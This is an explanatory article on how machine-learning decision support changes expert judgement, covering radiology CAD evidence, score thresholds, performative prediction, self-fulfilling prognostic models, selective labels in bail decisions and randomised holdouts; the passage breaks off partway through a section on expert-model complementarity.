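# How machine learning changes expert decision-making: technical and organisational problems, and who decides

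## What changes when a learned system joins an expert's decision

Many radiologists, judges, social workers and recruiters now decide individual cases with advice from a computer. This is usually called decision support, meaning that a model advises and a person formally decides. In most newer arrangements the model is a learned system, which is software whose rule for turning inputs into a prediction or recommendation is derived from data rather than written by a programmer. Whether the model is more accurate than the expert matters, but installing a model in a hospital or court also rearranges the work around the judgement, and some of that would happen even if the two were equally accurate.

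### One scan, with and without a model

A chest CT scan is a stack of cross-sectional X-ray images, which a radiologist searches for nodules, small growths that are occasionally early cancers. Without a model, she opens the next scan in the queue, searches it and dictates a report. If she works with a model, the software might already have circled two spots by the time she opens the scan.

Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford University, gave Knowable Magazine a hypothetical example in which the tool detects 95% of nodules and radiologists detect 90%. Out of 100 nodules, the tool misses five. If the radiologist's misses are unrelated to the tool's, she will catch four or five of those. If the same nodules are hard for both, she may catch none. Langlotz expects her to catch some, since people and software tend to fail on different images. But these estimates hold only if she searches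 the scan as carefully as she would alone, and there are several reasons to doubt that she will.

A learned system may change the order in which an expert works. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes products that rearrange a radiologist's worklist so that critical cases come first. Patients the model flags move up the list and the rest move down, so a patient whose urgent finding the model missed waits longer than under first come, first served.

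The model's circles also change what the radiologist notices. They can draw her eye to a corner she would have skipped, and away from places with no circle. Kudina and de Boer (2021) argue in *Co-designing diagnosis* that learned systems widen and narrow medical attention at the same time. Experts searching for one thing can miss another even without software. The paper recounts an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched lung scans for nodules, and 83% of them failed to notice a picture of a gorilla that the experimenters had put there. Eye-tracking showed that most of those who missed it had looked straight at it.

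The software can also change how readily a radiologist acts on a suspicion, even if her ability to tell a nodule from a scar stays the same. She might order a follow-up scan for a faint spot because the software circled it, when on her own she might have put it down as scar tissue. Or she might let a doubtful spot go because the software left it unmarked.

A learned system also changes the record that a radiologist's decision leaves. Some products draft the report, so the line "no nodules" may mean that she searched carefully or that nobody edited the default text. Follow-up scans go mostly to patients whom somebody flagged, so the hospital finds out much less often whether the report was right about the rest. If a developer trains the next model on these files, the training data will lack many of those patients' outcomes.

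Someone also has to answer for the result. Works in Progress quotes standard language from malpractice insurance contracts that limits cover to readings that a licensed physician has reviewed and authenticated. The radiologist therefore signs off on a judgement that the software influenced. If she rejects the model's advice and is wrong, there will be a record that she had a warning.

An override is a decision by the expert that departs from the model's recommendation. How often experts override the model depends partly on their discretion, which is how far their organisation lets them depart from the model's recommendations without penalty. If a hospital requires its radiologists to give a written reason for every override but not for agreement, it reduces their discretion without changing their formal authority.

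### Scores, thresholds and the mix of errors

Most systems of this kind give each case a score that rises with the estimated chance that it is a true case. The vendor, the hospital or occasionally the expert then picks a threshold, and the system flags every case that scores above it. Two measures describe the result: sensitivity, the share of true cases that the system flags, and specificity, the share of other cases that it leaves unflagged.

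Suppose 1,000 patients are scanned, of whom 50 (5%) have the disease and 950 do not. The invented figures below show what one model might do at three settings.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | True cases flagged | False alarms | Scans flagged in all | Cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 96% | 80% | 48 | 190 | 238 | 2 |
| Middle | 90% | 90% | 45 | 95 | 140 | 5 |
| High | 70% | 98% | 35 | 19 | 54 | 15 |

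The model is the same in every row. Lowering the threshold from high to middle finds ten more cases but adds 76 false alarms, about eight for each extra case. Lowering it from middle to low finds three more cases and adds another 95 false alarms, about 32 for each. Whether the second change is worthwhile depends on how bad a missed case is compared with 32 unnecessary reviews, which data about scans can't determine. That is a choice about patients and staff time, but the manufacturer has often set the threshold before the radiologist receives the system.

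The workload depends on how the hospital uses the flags. If radiologists still read all 1,000 scans, the flags add to their existing work. If they read only the flagged scans, the middle setting leaves them 140 to read, but nobody looks at the five cases the system missed.

At the middle setting, 95 of the 140 flags are wrong, so a perfect radiologist would override about two flags in three. She would also agree with the model on 855 of the 860 scans it did not flag. The rate of agreement is therefore a poor measure of how well an expert is using a model unless one also knows the threshold and how common the disease is. When the disease is rare, a much larger share of the flags is wrong. If only five of the 1,000 patients had the disease, the same setting would produce about 100 false alarms for four or five true cases, which is roughly the proportion in breast-cancer screening.

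### Formulas, rules and marked mammograms

The argument over whether experts should take advice from a calculation is older than machine learning. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, distinguish two ways of combining the same facts about a person into a prediction. In the clinical method, somebody considers the facts informally, perhaps with colleagues. In the mechanical method, a fixed procedure, such as an equation, produces the prediction. The psychologist Paul Meehl had compared the two in a 1954 book and found that the formula usually did at least as well as the clinician.

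Later work mostly bore him out, though by a smaller margin than his reputation might suggest. Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found mechanical prediction about 10% more accurate on average. It was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, which means that in more than half of them it was not. These comparisons are also contests. They put the clinician on one side and the formula on the other, and a formula that wins such a contest may still do little good as an adviser if clinicians ignore it in the wrong cases. (Meehl himself allowed for a clinician who knows a rare, decisive fact that the formula lacks, his "broken leg" case.)

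In the 1970s a group at Stanford went beyond formulas with MYCIN, an expert system. This was a program that applied several hundred if-then rules, drawn from specialists' knowledge, to work out which bacteria were causing a serious infection and which antibiotic to give. It never entered routine clinical use. A physician had to sit at a terminal and type answers to a long series of questions, at a time when hospitals kept most of their records on paper, and it was unclear who would answer for a bad recommendation. Harper and Randall (2024), in *Machine Learning and the Work of the User*, note a limit of expert systems in general, which is that they succeeded on narrow, well-defined tasks where people had already worked out the right course of action. Learned systems don't need everything written down as rules. They match new cases to patterns in old ones and settle for the best fit, though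 people still have to decide which patterns matter and, often, label the examples.

The first mass deployment of a learned system was in breast screening. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, for the radiologist to accept or dismiss. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it in 1998. Three years later, radiologists were using it on fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015).

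In 2001 Congress extended coverage under Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older Americans, to computer-aided detection (CAD), as *Short-Term Outcomes of Screening Mammography Using Computer-Aided Detection* (Fenton, Xing and colleagues, 2013) recounts, and Medicare increased its payment in 2002. By 2003 the add-on fee was $19.13 a mammogram, with $3.31 for the physician's work and $15.82 for the technical side, according to AuntMinnie's *U.S. increases CAD reimbursement* (2003). *How widely is computer-aided detection used in screening and diagnostic mammography?* (2010) reports that CAD accompanied 39% of Medicare screening mammograms in 2004 and 74% in 2008, with a higher share in private offices (81%) than in hospitals (70%). The timing suggests that the fee contributed a good deal to this growth, but it can't have been the only cause, since clinics were moving from film to digital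 images in the same years, which made CAD easier to add.

Evidence from ordinary practice came after the software was already widespread. A team under Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, followed more than 222,000 women from 1998 to 2002 at 43 facilities in three states, seven of which adopted CAD during the study. Ridley (2007) reports in *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism* that specificity at those seven fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, which is 30 more false alarms for every 1,000 women without cancer, and biopsies rose by 19.7%. Sensitivity rose from 80% to 84%, which could easily have been due to chance, and the number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20.

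Radiologists with CAD marks in front of them called more women back, and their readings also separated cancers from non-cancers less well. The team estimated the area under the ROC curve, which measures that separation across all possible thresholds (1.0 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing), at 0.871 with CAD and 0.919 without. A lower threshold for recall could explain the extra recalls but not this difference, because shifting the threshold alone does not change the area under the curve.

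Critics pointed out that the CAD sites had less experienced radiologists and women at lower risk, and that the software was an old version. Stephen Feig, a radiologist at the University of California, Irvine, noted that a larger share of the cancers found after adoption were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts, and took this as a sign of earlier detection. Fenton answered that many of these growths may develop too slowly ever to trouble the woman. Critics also objected that the sites were still learning to use CAD. He replied that they had used it for 18 months on average and that leaving out the first three months made no substantive difference. Comparing the same seven sites before and after adoption partly answers the objection about different patients, but it cannot rule out the effects of other changes at those sites.

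A larger follow-up, 1.6 million mammograms in seven states, again found lower specificity with CAD and similar sensitivity for invasive cancers, as Yee (2011), in *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows*, reported. Lehman and colleagues then repeated the exercise on digital images, with 625,625 examinations from 2003 to 2009 and 271 radiologists. This time the false alarms had gone, and so had any sign of a benefit:

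| Digital screening | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 4.1 | 4.1 |

Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software did not change the results. Among 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without, sensitivity was lower with it (83.3%) than without it (89.6%). Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this finding because it comes from a subgroup and the radiologists were not randomly assigned to read with or without CAD.

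CAD software did well in the laboratory but little in the clinic, partly because it produced so many false marks and partly because readers using it missed cancers it had left unmarked. Lehman and colleagues calculate that, on the most optimistic assumptions, CAD would lead a radiologist to one extra cancer in 1,000 women, and she would have to dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks to find it. Works in Progress recounts a 2004 experiment in which specialists who read a set of films with the computer's prompts identified barely half of the cancers, while a second group reading the same films without prompts caught 68%. The gap was widest where the software had missed the cancer. Ridley quotes a practical rule from Carl D'Orsi, one of Fenton's co-authors, that radiologists should read the whole mammogram before turning CAD on and never drop a suspicion because the software left it unmarked.

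CAD spread despite this. By 2012, 83% of screening mammograms in the registries that Lehman and colleagues used were digital and read with CAD, which they estimated cost over $400 million a year. The separate fee for CAD lasted until the end of 2016. The American College of Radiology's *Breast Imaging Frequently Asked Questions Update 2019* (2019) explains that since 2017 a single billing code has covered a mammogram with or without CAD.

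### Advice in words

Today's image models are far better than the CAD of 2002, but many still answer only one question about one type of image. A radiologist would need dozens of them to cover an ordinary day, according to Works in Progress. General-purpose language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can instead take a patient's notes and return a paragraph with a likely diagnosis, some reasons and a suggested next test. Unlike a score, a paragraph has no threshold to adjust. To measure the sensitivity of such advice, an evaluator first has to decide which wordings count as a flag, and "a small opacity, probably benign" could be counted either way. Written reasons can also persuade a reader whether or not they are good, which a score of 0.83 alone can hardly do.

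Machine learning has gone furthest in radiology, which accounts for about three-quarters of the 1,400 AI-enabled devices that the Food and Drug Administration had cleared by early 2026, according to Knowable Magazine. But clearance is a poor guide to use. Works in Progress cites a 2024 estimate that 48% of radiologists used AI at all in their practice, and a 2025 survey in which only 19% of respondents who had begun piloting or deploying it reported a high degree of success. Training also lags. In a 2026 American Medical Association survey cited by Knowable Magazine, more than a quarter of physicians said they had received no training on AI.

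### What each kind of evidence can show

The history of CAD is a reason not to treat test results as evidence of performance in practice. A study mentioned in Works in Progress compared 27 mammogram readers' accuracy on a standard test set with their accuracy on their own patients, and found essentially no relationship between the two.

Controlled experiments are still the cleanest way to find out how advice affects a judgement, because the experimenter can show the same case with good advice, bad advice or none. However, no real patient depends on the decision, and disease is usually more common among the test cases than in practice. Randomised trials in working services give up some of that control to measure outcomes that matter to the service, such as cancers found or hours spent, though a trial of one product in one health system may not carry over to another. Records of systems in daily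 use cover far more cases over longer periods, but they are the most vulnerable to confounding, as Fenton's critics soon pointed out, and they contain outcomes only for the people whom somebody decided to follow up. Formal models help with this last problem by showing how using a prediction distorts the data that later seem to confirm it, provided that the models' assumptions hold.

Some changes take longer to appear than a trial lasts. To find out whether experts lose an ability, or never acquire it, researchers have to test them without the model after they have worked with it. Fieldwork, in which a researcher spends months watching people at work, can show how a radiologist's opinion became a "correct" label in a data set, or who began to defer to whom once people started using the model, but not how common either is. Statutes and court rulings establish who officially made a decision,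 which may not be the person who shaped it most. When an expert and a more accurate model disagree about a patient, deciding what to believe requires both measurements of past accuracy and an argument about what counts as a good reason to defer.

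## Formal models: how using a prediction alters the evidence about it

People usually check a model by comparing its predictions with what happened afterwards. This works for rain, because the forecast doesn't affect whether it rains. It works less well when acting on the prediction can change the outcome. A bank that expects an applicant to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes the loan harder to repay. If the applicant then defaults, the bank counts the prediction as correct. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to introduce performative predictions, whose use changes the outcomes or data they are about.

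### Stable models and optimal models

Textbook machine learning assumes that cases come from one fixed source. Perdomo and colleagues let the source depend on the model in use. Their notation is short:

- θ (theta) stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and that settle what the model predicts for each case.
- Z = (X, Y) is a case, where X is what the bank knows about the applicant and Y is the outcome.
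- D(θ) is the distribution of cases that results when people make decisions with model θ.
- ℓ(Z; θ) is the loss, a measure of how wrong model θ is about case Z, such as the squared difference between prediction and outcome.
- PR(θ) is the performative risk, the average of ℓ(Z; θ) over cases Z that come from D(θ).

Because θ appears twice in the performative risk, changing the parameters changes both the predictions and the cases they are tested on. A model is performatively optimal, written θ_PO, if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable, written θ_PS, if no other model has a lower average loss on D(θ_PS), the data produced by using θ_PS. A team that retrains on fresh data and gets the same model back has a stable model, but it may not be optimal, because the team has compared the alternatives only on data that the current model shaped, and each alternative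 would have produced different data if used.

The paper illustrates this with a biased coin, an example that is easy to restate in terms of loans. Suppose that with no model in use, 70% of borrowers with a poor credit record default and 30% of those with a good record do. The model has one parameter, θ, and predicts a default rate of 50% plus θ for a poor record and 50% minus θ for a good one. Lenders set interest rates according to these predictions, which raises the true default rate by 0.2 × θ for borrowers with a poor record and lowers it by the same amount for those with a good one.

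Training on the old data gives θ = 0.20, which predicts that 70% of borrowers with poor records will default. Once the bank uses that model, 74% of them default. Retraining gives θ = 0.24, after which 74.8% default, and further rounds approach the stable model, θ = 0.25, where the predicted and actual default rates are both 75%. The optimal model has θ = 0.33. It predicts that 83% of borrowers with poor records will default, and about 77% do, but its average squared error is 0.183, compared with 0.188 for the stable model. Exaggerating the prediction lowers the error because it moves both groups' default rates closer to 0% or 100%, which makes outcomes easier to predict. "Optimal" refers only to prediction error. Borrowers with poor records default more often under the optimal model than under the stable one.

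Retraining does not always converge. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β, where ε is the sensitivity of the data, meaning how far the distribution of cases can move for a given change in the model's parameters. The loss has a curvature of at least γ around its minimum, and β limits how abruptly its slope can change. If the data shift too much in response to the model, retraining can cycle between models. In the paper's simplest example of failure, the event never happens when the model gives it a chance of one half or more, and always happens otherwise, so retraining produces predictions of 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. A traffic forecast that sent every driver to the other road would behave in much the same way.

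A stable model is close to optimal if the data react only weakly to changes in the model. Perdomo and colleagues show that the distance between a stable model and an optimal one is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the maximum rate at which the loss changes between similar cases. Without such conditions, stable models can be far from optimal, as Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) warn in *Outside the Echo Chamber*. They also work out when a developer could minimise the performative risk directly. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) confirms that, in general, stability does not imply optimality or vice versa.

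How much of this applies to a hospital depends mostly on the map D. The theory requires a given model to produce the same distribution of cases whenever it is used. That seems unlikely if doctors become more or less willing to follow the software, or if a new drug arrives. The convergence proof also needs a loss with a single well-behaved minimum in the parameters, which neural networks generally lack. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) partly avoids this problem by letting the data depend on the model's predictions instead of its parameters. The original paper also contains little about the size of ε in practice. Perdomo and colleagues tested their results on real credit records but simulated the applicants' reactions with a formula.

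### More deaths and a better score

Hospitals aim to keep their patients alive, and prediction error is at best a proxy for that. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) describe how this proxy can fail. They look at discrimination, which is how well a model's scores separate patients who will have an outcome from those who won't. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which Fenton's team also used for mammograms.

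In their example, a cancer centre wants to give less radiotherapy to patients near the end of life because of the side effects. It decides to treat only those with the longest expected survival, and builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn the treatment from the patients it was helping.

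To illustrate the effect on the AUC, suppose the centre has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. When it treats everyone, 60 of the slow group and 40 of the fast group are alive after six months. When it stops treating the fast group, only 10 of that group survive to six months.

| | Everyone treated | Fast-growing tumours untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing: alive / dead | 60 / 40 | 60 / 40 |
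| Fast-growing: alive / dead | 40 / 60 | 10 / 90 |
| Deaths in all | 100 | 130 |
| Sensitivity | 60 ÷ 100 = 0.60 | 60 ÷ 70 = 0.86 |
| Specificity | 60 ÷ 100 = 0.60 | 90 ÷ 130 = 0.69 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.77 |

The model predicts survival, so the "true cases" are the survivors. It gives the slow group a high score and the fast group a low one. Sensitivity is the share of survivors who had the high score, and specificity is the share of the dead who had the low score. With only two scores, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, as van Amsterdam and colleagues show in an appendix to their preprint. The AUC is therefore (0.60 + 0.60) ÷ 2 = 0.60 before the change and (0.857 + 0.692) ÷ 2 = 0.77 after it.

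Thirty more people have died, yet the AUC has clearly improved. All the extra deaths are among patients with low scores, where a death raises the AUC.

van Amsterdam and colleagues prove this for a deliberately simple setting. The model uses one yes-or-no feature. Before it arrived, doctors treated everyone or no one; afterwards they treat only patients whose score is above a threshold, and the mix of patients stays the same. If the predicted outcome is a good one, such as survival, and the treatment harms neither group, the AUC after deployment cannot be lower than before. Deployment does harm whenever the group that lost the treatment had been benefiting from it. The model's accuracy on historical data appears nowhere in these conditions, so an excellent validation study offers no protection. Their simulations suggest that the treatment effects need not be extreme, and in some harmful cases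 the AUC rose by more than 0.1.

Calibration is the other standard check. A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match the observed rates, so that 40% of patients given a 40% chance of survival do survive. This check would detect the harm in the radiotherapy example, since the model still predicts 40% survival for the fast group and only 10% survive. However, the model would also fail the check if the treatment decisions had gone well and 70% had survived. The paper proves that if a model is calibrated on the historical data and remains calibrated once doctors act on it, then using it has not changed outcomes, at least in this setting, because for each group either the treatment stayed the same or the choice of treatment makes no difference to the outcome.

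A useful model can therefore appear to perform badly. Suppose that without any preventive drug, 40 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients have a heart attack. If heart attacks are the positive cases, sensitivity is 40 ÷ 50 = 0.80, specificity is 90 ÷ 150 = 0.60, and the AUC is 0.70. Doctors then give the drug to everyone in the high-risk group, and only 15 of them have a heart attack. Sensitivity falls to 15 ÷ 25 = 0.60, specificity falls to 90 ÷ 175 = 0.51, and the AUC falls to 0.56. The model has helped to prevent 25 heart attacks, but its AUC is now little better than that of random guessing. A hospital that judged it by the AUC would probably switch it off. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest considering this possibility when a model performs poorly in daily use, as a widely used sepsis model did in 2021, although a model can also score badly because its predictions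 are poor.

The direction of the AUC can still be informative to someone who knows what doctors did before. Under the paper's assumptions there are eight combinations:

| Who gets treated with the model | Before the model | If the AUC rises, use of the model was | If the AUC falls, it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients likely to do well | Everyone treated | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients likely to do well | No one treated | Beneficial | Harmful |
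| Patients likely to do badly | Everyone treated | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients likely to do badly | No one treated | Harmful | Beneficial |

van Amsterdam and colleagues offer this for finding out afterwards whether a model did damage, and advise against relying on it for new ones. They also note that guidance from American and European medicines regulators has mostly recommended monitoring predictive performance, which is the quantity that misleads here.

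The theorem's assumptions are narrow. Real models use dozens of features, and before a model is introduced, doctors have usually been treating some patients and not others. Doctors also override models, but partial compliance does not remove the problem. If doctors in the radiotherapy example had withdrawn treatment from a random half of the fast group, there would have been 15 extra deaths instead of 30, and the AUC would still have risen, to 0.68. The theorem shows that the pattern can occur under ordinary conditions, but only hospital records or trials could show how often it has. The paper names one practice where it could arise: prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer, such as the Manchester score, which exist partly to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that doctors expect to be futile.

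### Bail and the outcomes nobody sees

After the cancer centre changes its policy, it no longer sees how patients with fast-growing tumours do when they get radiotherapy. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes the same problem for ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Suppose an intensive care unit refuses ECMO to patients whose predicted survival is below 10%, and this rules out people who have had a stem-cell transplant. ECMO might improve enough over the next few years that many of them would survive with it, but the unit would not find out because none of them would receive it.

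Selective labels are outcomes recorded only for cases in which somebody made a particular decision. Bail is the standard example. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant goes home or waits in jail for the court date. The court learns whether a released defendant turns up, but a jailed defendant can't fail to appear, so nobody learns what he would have done if released.

Judges see things that are not in the case file, which causes trouble both for training a model and for comparing it with judges. Of the defendants with three missed court dates, a judge might release only those whose family came to the hearing and promised to bring them back. Most of these defendants then appear in court. A model that has only the file will learn that people with three missed dates are fairly safe to release, and will recommend releasing all of them, including those whose family did not come.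 The model will look accurate when it is tested on the defendants the judge released.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, tried to get round this with several hundred thousand New York City cases. Judges there differ in how many people they release, but chance largely determines which judge hears a case, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. In another invented example, each judge hears 100 cases. The lenient judge releases 90 people, of whom 18 fail to appear, and the strict judge releases 80, of whom 13 fail to appear. The researcher uses the model to pick the ten people with the highest predicted risk from the lenient judge's 90, and counts them as jailed. If eight of those ten were among the 18 who failed to appear, that leaves 80 people released and ten failures, three fewer than under the strict judge. Every outcome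 in this calculation is on record because the lenient judge released all 90.

The method can simulate jailing more people than a lenient judge does, but it cannot simulate releasing someone whom every judge would jail. The model also starts from a pool that a judge has already filtered. If lenient judges were unusually good at using what they saw in the courtroom to choose the ten people they jailed, the model would get credit for their insight. The comparison therefore requires lenient and strict judges to be about equally good at this.

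The study's best-known figures come from a broader simulation, in which the model re-ranks all defendants. It suggested that failures to appear (which the paper calls "crime" for short) could fall by up to 24.7% with no more people in jail, or the number in jail by up to 41.9% with no more failures. Because this simulation releases some people whom judges had jailed, Kleinberg and colleagues had to estimate how those people would have behaved from the records of similar defendants who were released, which brings back some of the original problem. The simulation also replaces the judges' decisions with the model's ranking. A court that used the model as decision support would get some mixture of the two, and the simulation doesn't show what that mixture would be. A judge may also have aims other than court appearance, such as avoiding violence or racial disparity, and a model can seem to do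 better than she does because those aims are left out of the comparison. Kleinberg and colleagues checked several such aims and reported that the gains survived, but they could only check aims that could be measured in the data.

### A supervisor who can't find out

Missing outcomes also affect the expert, who has to judge from experience whether to trust the model. de Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, model a decision-maker, say a doctor, who supervises a machine through a long series of cases and decides each time whether to order a biopsy. A fixed share of the cases, p, need one. The doctor forms her own opinion and sees the machine's. She doesn't know whether the machine is better or worse than she is, so her belief that it is better is a probability. She orders a biopsy if the chance of disease, given both opinions and her belief about the machine, is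 high enough. If she orders it, she learns whether the patient has the disease and updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Otherwise, her belief doesn't change.

What she can learn depends on how much she already trusts the machine. If she trusts it little, she orders a biopsy whenever her own opinion is "yes". The machine's advice will have been "yes" in some of these cases and "no" in others, so the results test both kinds of advice, and her belief moves towards the truth. If she trusts it a lot, she orders a biopsy only when the machine recommends one. She then sees its hits and false alarms but never the cancers it missed, and the healthy patients it correctly left alone do not raise her trust in it.

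Suppose, for illustration, that the better machine has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, and the worse one 70% for both. For a doctor who follows the machine, each hit multiplies the odds that the machine is the better one by 0.90 ÷ 0.70, or about 1.3. Each false alarm multiplies them by 0.10 ÷ 0.30, or about a third, so it takes more than four hits to offset one false alarm. With these accuracies, the formulas in de Véricourt and Gurkan's appendix give two critical values for p, about 33% and 65%.

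If fewer than 33% of cases need a biopsy, a doctor with the better machine never settles on whether to trust it. False alarms reduce her trust until she returns to her own opinion, which allows a fairer comparison that restores her trust, and the cycle repeats. If more than 65% of cases need a biopsy, a doctor with the worse machine may become permanently convinced that it is the better one, because she keeps seeing its hits but not its misses. Between these values, she eventually reaches the right answer with either machine. Screening programmes, with perhaps five cancers in 1,000 women, are far below the 33% threshold.

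One consequence is that an expert who keeps overriding a better machine need not be prejudiced against machines. Her work may never have given her the evidence to tell that the machine is better. ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know* explains this point for a general audience.

The result assumes that the supervisor does not learn in any other way. She never orders a biopsy out of curiosity, and she draws no conclusions from how often the machine recommends against one. In medicine, missed cancers also tend to be discovered later, sometimes at another hospital. A screening service that checked its "all clear" letters against a cancer registry two years later would recover many of the outcomes that the model assumes are lost, and it could pool them across all its doctors. The model seems more realistic for decisions where no later record shows what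 was missed, such as rejecting a job applicant.

### Retraining on the model's own results

Developers usually respond to falling accuracy by retraining on recent data. In the radiotherapy example, this would remove the only remaining sign of a problem. The first model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 10% survive, so the records show that it is miscalibrated. A model retrained on those records predicts 10% and is perfectly calibrated. The centre then has no reason to start treating these patients again, so next year's data will look the same. In Perdomo's terms, the model is stable. Its average squared error (0.165) is even lower than that of a calibrated model when everyone was treated (0.24), because outcomes are easier to predict in a group where nearly everyone dies.

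When predictions are used for prevention, retraining can produce the opposite mistake. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works on performative prediction, uses hospital readmission as its example of a self-defeating prediction. Suppose 30% of discharged patients who live alone are readmitted within a month, against 15% of the rest. The hospital phones everyone whose predicted risk is above 20%, and the calls reduce the rate for people living alone to 15%. A model retrained on that year's records assigns no extra risk to living alone. The hospital therefore stops calling these patients, their readmission rate returns to 30%, and the next retrained model rates them as high-risk again.

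Selection also alters the evidence. Fybish and Susnjak point out that a lender's later data contain only the loans it approved, and that a group screened out by one model can shrink or disappear in the data used for the next. Using expert opinions as labels creates another problem. If the software doesn't circle a faint spot, a radiologist may report the scan as normal, and if a developer uses her report as ground truth, the next model learns that such spots are normal. Its measured accuracy will rise because the earlier software influenced the labels used to test it. Experts also disagree about such labels when no software is involved. Biopsy results would be a more independent standard, but they exist only for patients who were referred for a biopsy.

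The 2024 article *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes "transformative" self-fulfilling prophecies, which change the outcome, from "operative" ones, which change only how it comes about. If a patient dies after doctors withdraw treatment because a model predicted death, he might have died anyway, or he might have lived with treatment. The hospital's records look the same in both cases, so retraining the model on more such records doesn't help to tell them apart.

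### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is to log the score, the threshold, the model version, whether the expert saw the advice before deciding, and what she then did. With such a log, the hospital in the readmission example could see that the patients who lived alone were also the ones it had phoned. The 2026 article *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and looking for cases in which doctors had no access to a prediction or treated the patient despite a bad one. This leaves less data, and uninfluenced cases become rarer as more hospitals adopt such models. Patients whom doctors treated against the advice are also not typical, since the doctors presumably had a reason. Logging takes staff time too, especially if experts have to write down an opinion before seeing the score, and it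 creates a record of ignored warnings, which physicians worry could make them liable.

A more ambitious remedy, recommended by van Amsterdam and colleagues, is to predict how long each patient would live with radiotherapy and how long without. The difference is the causal effect of treatment, which the centre needed to know. The radiotherapy model instead estimated how long patients would live under the existing policy. Estimating the effect requires either large randomised trials with detailed information about each patient, which are expensive and often don't exist, or ordinary records that are assumed to include everything that influenced both the doctor's choice and the patient's outcome. Bail files don't meet that assumption if judges respond to things they see in court that the files omit. In the radiotherapy example, the records would be useless because the centre had treated everyone,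 so they contain no untreated patients for comparison.

A randomised holdout avoids these assumptions. The hospital withholds the model's advice for a random share of cases, handles those as it did before, and compares the outcomes. Suppose the cancer centre had 1,000 patients with fast-growing tumours and kept 100 of them, chosen at random, under the old policy. About 40 of the 100 would be alive after six months, against about 90 of the other 900. The centre would quickly notice the difference between 40% and 10% survival. It can still compute scores for the holdout patients without showing them to clinicians, so developers also get training data that the advice has not affected.

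Getting this evidence can harm the patients in the holdout, however. In the heart-attack example, 100 high-risk patients in a holdout would have 40 heart attacks instead of 15. The main justification for the holdout is that nobody can know beforehand whether a new model resembles the heart-attack model or the radiotherapy one. This justification weakens as results come in, but a hospital that then ends the holdout has no comparison group when the vendor releases a new version.

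Holdouts can also be contaminated, because a doctor who sees the model's advice for nine patients in ten will soon learn the pattern and apply it to the tenth. A cluster randomised trial, which randomly assigns caregivers to have access to the model or not, largely avoids this. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call it the best experiment for showing that a model is safe to deploy. But such a trial needs many more patients to reach a firm answer, because patients of the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes. A before-and-after comparison of deaths is cheaper, and better than monitoring the AUC, but other things may have changed at the same time, as at Fenton's mammography sites.

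Even a well-run holdout does little to solve the problem of selective labels. Judges who don't see the score still jail some defendants, and no one learns what those defendants would have done if released. To find out, a court would have to release some defendants at random. That might be reasonable in close cases, where the judge would accept either decision, but hardly for defendants whom every judge jails, and the records contain the least information about them.

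## Controlled experiments: how a model's advice shifts an expert's judgement

Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Experimenters can avoid this problem by choosing old cases whose answers specialists have already agreed on, and showing them to experts with and without a model's advice. In these experiments, advice from a good model usually makes people more accurate. Complementarity, in which expert and model together do better than either alone, is much less common.

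### When two opinions beat the better one

Suppose an expert and a model both answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether an X-ray shows a fracture. The expert is right 80% of the time and the model 85%. Their errors are independent, so a case that fools the expert is no more likely than any other to fool the model. Out of 100 cases, on average:

- both are right in 68 (0.80 × 0.85)
- only the expert is right in 12 (0.80 × 0.15)
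- only the model is right in 17 (0.20 × 0.85)
- both are wrong in 3 (0.20 × 0.15)

When the expert and the model agree, the pair keeps their shared answer, which is right in 68 cases and wrong in 3. They disagree in the other 29. If the pair picks the right side in a share q of these, it gets 68 + 29q cases right, which beats the model's 85 only if q is above 17 ÷ 29, or 58.6%. Picking the right side every time would give 97, and tossing a coin would give 82.5 on average, which is better than the expert alone but worse than the model.

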